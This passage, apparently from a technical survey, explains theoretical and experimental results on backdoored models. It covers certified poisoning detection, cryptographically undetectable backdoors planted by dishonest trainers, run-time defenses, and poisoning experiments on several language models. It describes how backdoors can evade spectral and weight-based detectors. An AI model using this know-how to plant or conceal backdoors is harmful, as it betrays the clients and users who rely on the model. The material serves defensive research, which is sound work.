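In this formula, σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The model assigns the target label with probability p to the triggered input and with probability at most q to a noisy version without the trigger. The last term, ζ, is an upper bound on the change in probabilities for the triggered input. The theorem also assumes that noise makes the target label less likely on triggered inputs, and the method assumes that the preliminary model has learned the backdoor. Checking the certificate requires knowing the trigger and the target class, but running the detector doesn't.

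However, the proof shows only that if the change in probabilities is at most ζ, the trigger must be at least this long. It doesn't show that a long trigger keeps the change small. When the trigger is very long, the proof's lower limit on the change drops to zero or below, so the change could have any value. The certificate therefore has not been proven to guarantee detection.

Lin and colleagues prove that the expected false-alarm rate is at most about 6% at their usual setting if clean inputs come from the same distribution as the 100 trusted examples. In their certification tests on CIFAR-10, the detector found between 90.4% and 99.9% of the poisoned examples, but it also flagged between 5.9% and 29.6% of the clean ones. The highest of these false-alarm rates are too far above 6% to be due to chance. One possible cause is that the model has trained on the examples under inspection but not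 on the trusted ones, so even clean training examples may look unusually stable.

The detector was less reliable against small triggers when some classes had far fewer examples than others. With 10% poison, these attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The detector found 99.7% of the poisoned examples when the classes were equally large, but only 46.5% when the largest class had 200 times as many examples as the smallest.

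## Undetectable backdoors planted by the model's trainer

A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data, so searching the training set for outliers or influential examples won't find it. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a model that does well on every test set the bank tries, then sells applicants a tiny change to their profile that guarantees approval.

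The bank has the finished model and possibly the training data. Instead of asking which examples are poisoned, it has to ask whether an honest company might have delivered this model. For some kinds of network, no feasible test can determine this if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

### Computational undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two random procedures. An honest training algorithm produces a model h. A dishonest one produces a model h̃ and a secret key, which turns an input into a nearby input with a different output. The backdoor is undetectable relative to the honest algorithm if, for every test A that runs in feasible time, the difference

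|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the problem's size. It follows that the backdoored model must be about as accurate as the honest one and that triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data. Otherwise, measuring accuracy would expose the backdoor.

Undetectability is defined relative to a particular honest training algorithm. Weights that are normal for one algorithm could be very suspicious for another, so a proof of undetectability doesn't apply if the client insists on a different algorithm.

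The strength of the result depends on what the tester can examine. If the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs, an undetectable backdoor exists for every training algorithm. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Without the key, no feasible procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds even for someone who has the weights, although the weights may show that there is a backdoor. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

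A backdoor is much harder to hide from a test that can examine every weight and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that undetectable backdoors are still possible in two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights and an output layer that is the only part trained. For the kind that uses cosine units, the proof assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids are infeasible to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

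The other kind uses ReLU units and relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which is closely related to spectral signatures. Sparse PCA is the problem of telling whether a cloud of random points has slightly more variance along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. If the extra variance is small enough, random variation in other directions hides it from the spectral method. An exhaustive search could still find it, but for a direction involving 20 of 1,000 coordinates, it would have to search about 10^41 possible sets. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE must therefore fail on these models.

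These results have several limits:

- Practitioners usually train every layer of a network. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random weights would survive that.
- A client who supplies the random numbers for training and can verify that the trainer used them would prevent the attack.
- The key may give the trainer little special power. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, for the cosine networks, a user without the key can feasibly find more effective alterations than the key provides.

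### Statistical undetectability

Bogdanov and colleagues' guarantee, which holds even against unlimited computing time, covers a family of deep networks with three restrictions:

- The first layer has random, normally distributed weights that stay frozen during training. It compresses n input numbers into m, where m is much smaller than n.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances. If g is the function they compute, then α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v, where α and β are positive constants.
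- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like pixel values.

For these networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most Õ(√(m/n)), where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those, a first layer that compresses 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a distance of at most 0.1. An ideal observer who must decide whether a model is honest or backdoored would then be wrong at least 45% of the time.

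This backdoor's key lets the trainer take any input and find a distant one with almost the same output, which Bogdanov and colleagues call a collision. An attacker could use a collision to cause a false match in a system that compares images by their outputs. Because the backdoor doesn't switch inputs to a target class, the attack success rate doesn't directly apply.

Honest models in this family almost always contain collisions too, because the first layer compresses so many possible inputs into so few numbers. The dishonest trainer simply knows one. Under the same kind of assumption about high-dimensional grids, nobody without the key can feasibly find a collision nearly as close. An observer with unlimited time could find one by exhaustive search, but that wouldn't show whether the trainer was dishonest. An observer who has the key can check the key by running the model on two inputs.

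Unlike Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee, this one holds against tests of any speed, but the margin it allows is small instead of negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a fast test that achieves a margin of order √(m/n). It adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, because the total is slightly smaller on average in a backdoored model. The weights therefore contain a trace, but it is very faint when m/n is small.

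The demonstration used clothing images with 784 pixels and a first layer with 256 outputs, so √(m/n) was 0.57. The theorem guarantees little at this size, and the paper leaves the exact distance to future work. The means and variances in the proof imply that the fast test would be right about 58% of the time if half the models were backdoored.

The network in the demonstration turned each image into a vector and was meant to give similar items nearby vectors. The vector for an altered image of an ankle boot was much closer to the original's than another boot's was. Comparing the altered and original images' vectors would reveal almost nothing, because the backdoor is designed to make them nearly equal even though the images themselves are far apart.

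In separate tests on a single random layer with 100 inputs, the planted collision was hundreds of millions of times closer than any collision found by three simple search methods. However, the theorem doesn't cover collisions that close. A layer of that size without a backdoor would almost certainly contain none, so an exhaustive search could identify the backdoored layer. Bogdanov and colleagues think feasible tests might still fail to detect the backdoor, but they haven't proved it.

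An ordinary classifier with ten classes falls outside this family, because reducing many numbers to ten scores doesn't preserve distances. Other work covers more practical classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove computational undetectability for pre-trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, but they compare the backdoored model with copies that have random noise in their weights, not with the result of an honest training run. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor that withstood several defenses in tests.

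### Judging an input at run time

A backdoored model's triggered inputs may look abnormal even if its weights look like those of an honestly trained model. The undetectability theorems apply to a defender who has the model but no triggered input. In Goldwasser and colleagues' single-layer networks, an observer with one triggered input can activate the backdoor on any other input.

A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's outputs over randomly perturbed copies of an input prevents small changes to the input from greatly changing the result. This reduces accuracy only slightly if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. But the defender must know roughly how large the trigger can be, and an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use a larger trigger.

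Christiano and colleagues study triggered inputs using a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first chooses an honest function f, which gives each input one of two labels. The attacker then receives a trigger x*, drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, and chooses a backdoored function f* that gives x* the opposite label from f but differs from f on at most a fraction η of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which pair it received.

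The attacker can't know the trigger x* when choosing f. Otherwise they could choose an f with a strange output on x* and then remove that output to make f*. The defender couldn't tell which function was the original.

The result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any single number either label, but given two numbers, they can't label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0.

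If the VC dimension is d and computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dη)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defense therefore works reliably when η is much smaller than 1/d, and can be no better than guessing when η is large enough relative to 1/d.

The defender can fail when ordinary inputs are drawn with equal probability from a set of d inputs for which every combination of labels is possible. If the attacker changes only the trigger's label, η equals 1/d. The new combination of labels is as plausible as the old one, so the defender cannot tell whether a label was changed.

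When η is much smaller, the defender can predict what the honest function would output on the suspicious input. The defender uses the received model to label a small sample of ordinary inputs, then learns a new function from those labels. The sample probably contains none of the inputs whose outputs the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the model.

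Christiano and colleagues' proof gives a failure rate of about 15dη, where d is the VC dimension and η is the fraction of ordinary inputs the backdoor affects. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one ordinary input in a million, the failure rate is 1.5%. But a neural network's VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the backdoor affects far fewer than one ordinary input in a billion. The theorem also assumes that the trigger is a random ordinary input, so it doesn't cover triggers such as an airplane image with a mark added.

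The voting method can take exponential time, but it becomes feasible if a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. If one-way functions exist and programs can be scrambled so that equivalent ones become indistinguishable (obfuscation), no feasible defense exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits.

Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the final label. If inputs are uniformly random, a change that affects very few of them requires a leaf at the end of a long series of tests, in either the original tree or the backdoored one, so the defender can look for a backdoor by counting the tests.

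Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion. The trigger must reach a leaf after 20 or more questions in at least one of the two trees. Less than 0.1% of random inputs take that many questions in the original tree. Rejecting any input that takes 20 or more questions therefore keeps both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate below 0.1%. Like detectors based on representations, this defense examines how the model processes a single input, but nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for ordinary neural networks.

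### Poisoned labels and learnable triggers

Undetectable backdoors rely on a trainer who controls more than the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines whether poisoning alone could give an attacker a similar advantage, through a trigger rule that works for the attacker but that no defender can feasibly reconstruct. Poisoning alone cannot do this if the rule affects training only through the labels.

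Let V(x) be 1 if an input x counts as a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels m inputs according to V and runs a training procedure that doesn't depend on V in any other way. Suppose the resulting backdoor fails on at most 5% of triggers and activates by mistake on at most 2% of other inputs. The proof has three steps:

1. Run the training procedure on the m labeled inputs.
2. Give the trained model a new input x, and let h(x) be 1 if the model produces the attacker's output and 0 otherwise.
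3. Compare h with V. They disagree only when the backdoor fails on a trigger or activates without one, so h is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

Installing the rule is therefore a way of learning it. A defender with m labeled observations of their own can run the same procedure and get a rule about as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. So if no feasible algorithm can learn V, no feasible training procedure can install it through poisoned labels.

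A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender with full access can read it. Otherwise, the key can influence the weights only through the labels, and the proof still applies.

The theorem is consistent with Goldwasser and colleagues' result, because their trainer hides information in the random numbers instead of the labels. The theorem also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs used to measure success. Dirty-label attacks can meet these conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover clean-label attacks, because their labels carry no information about the trigger.

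Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy trigger rule depended on whether the number at one secret position was at least 512, and the hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The defender received as many labeled examples as the attacker and trained the same base model to identify triggers.

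The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models. Accuracy is the average of the share of triggers classified correctly and the share of other inputs classified correctly, so random guessing would score 0.50.

| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
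| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker and defender improved together on the easy rule, but both stayed at chance on the hard one. The attacker's models reached 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples for the hard rule because they had memorized many of the labels, without learning a rule that worked on new inputs. Attack success alone would have been misleading, because Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's output on 30% of new triggers but also on 30% of inputs without a trigger.

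With only 16 numbers, the hard rule isn't secure in the cryptographic sense, but it is hard for the usual method of training neural networks, which the attacker used. The experiment therefore supports the theorem's prediction for ordinary training but doesn't test every feasible learning algorithm.

Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's average accuracy on these attacks was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. The attacks were harder for particular detectors to find, but a defender with enough labeled triggers could reconstruct their rules almost as well as the attacker could install them.

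Kaneko points out that reconstructing a rule from labeled triggers is very different from detecting a backdoor without them. A defender who could label the 500 marked airplanes as triggers wouldn't need a detector to find them. The proof also doesn't use the backdoored model's representations, since the defender trains a new model, so it gives no reason to expect poisoned examples to be separable in those representations.

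Defenders can sometimes get the labels from the backdoored model itself. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten text strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko generated candidate triggers with Piccolo, an existing method that searches for text likely to produce a given output. The backdoored model's response to each candidate provided the label.

With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The search also started from the attacker's chosen output, which a defender who only suspects a backdoor may not know.
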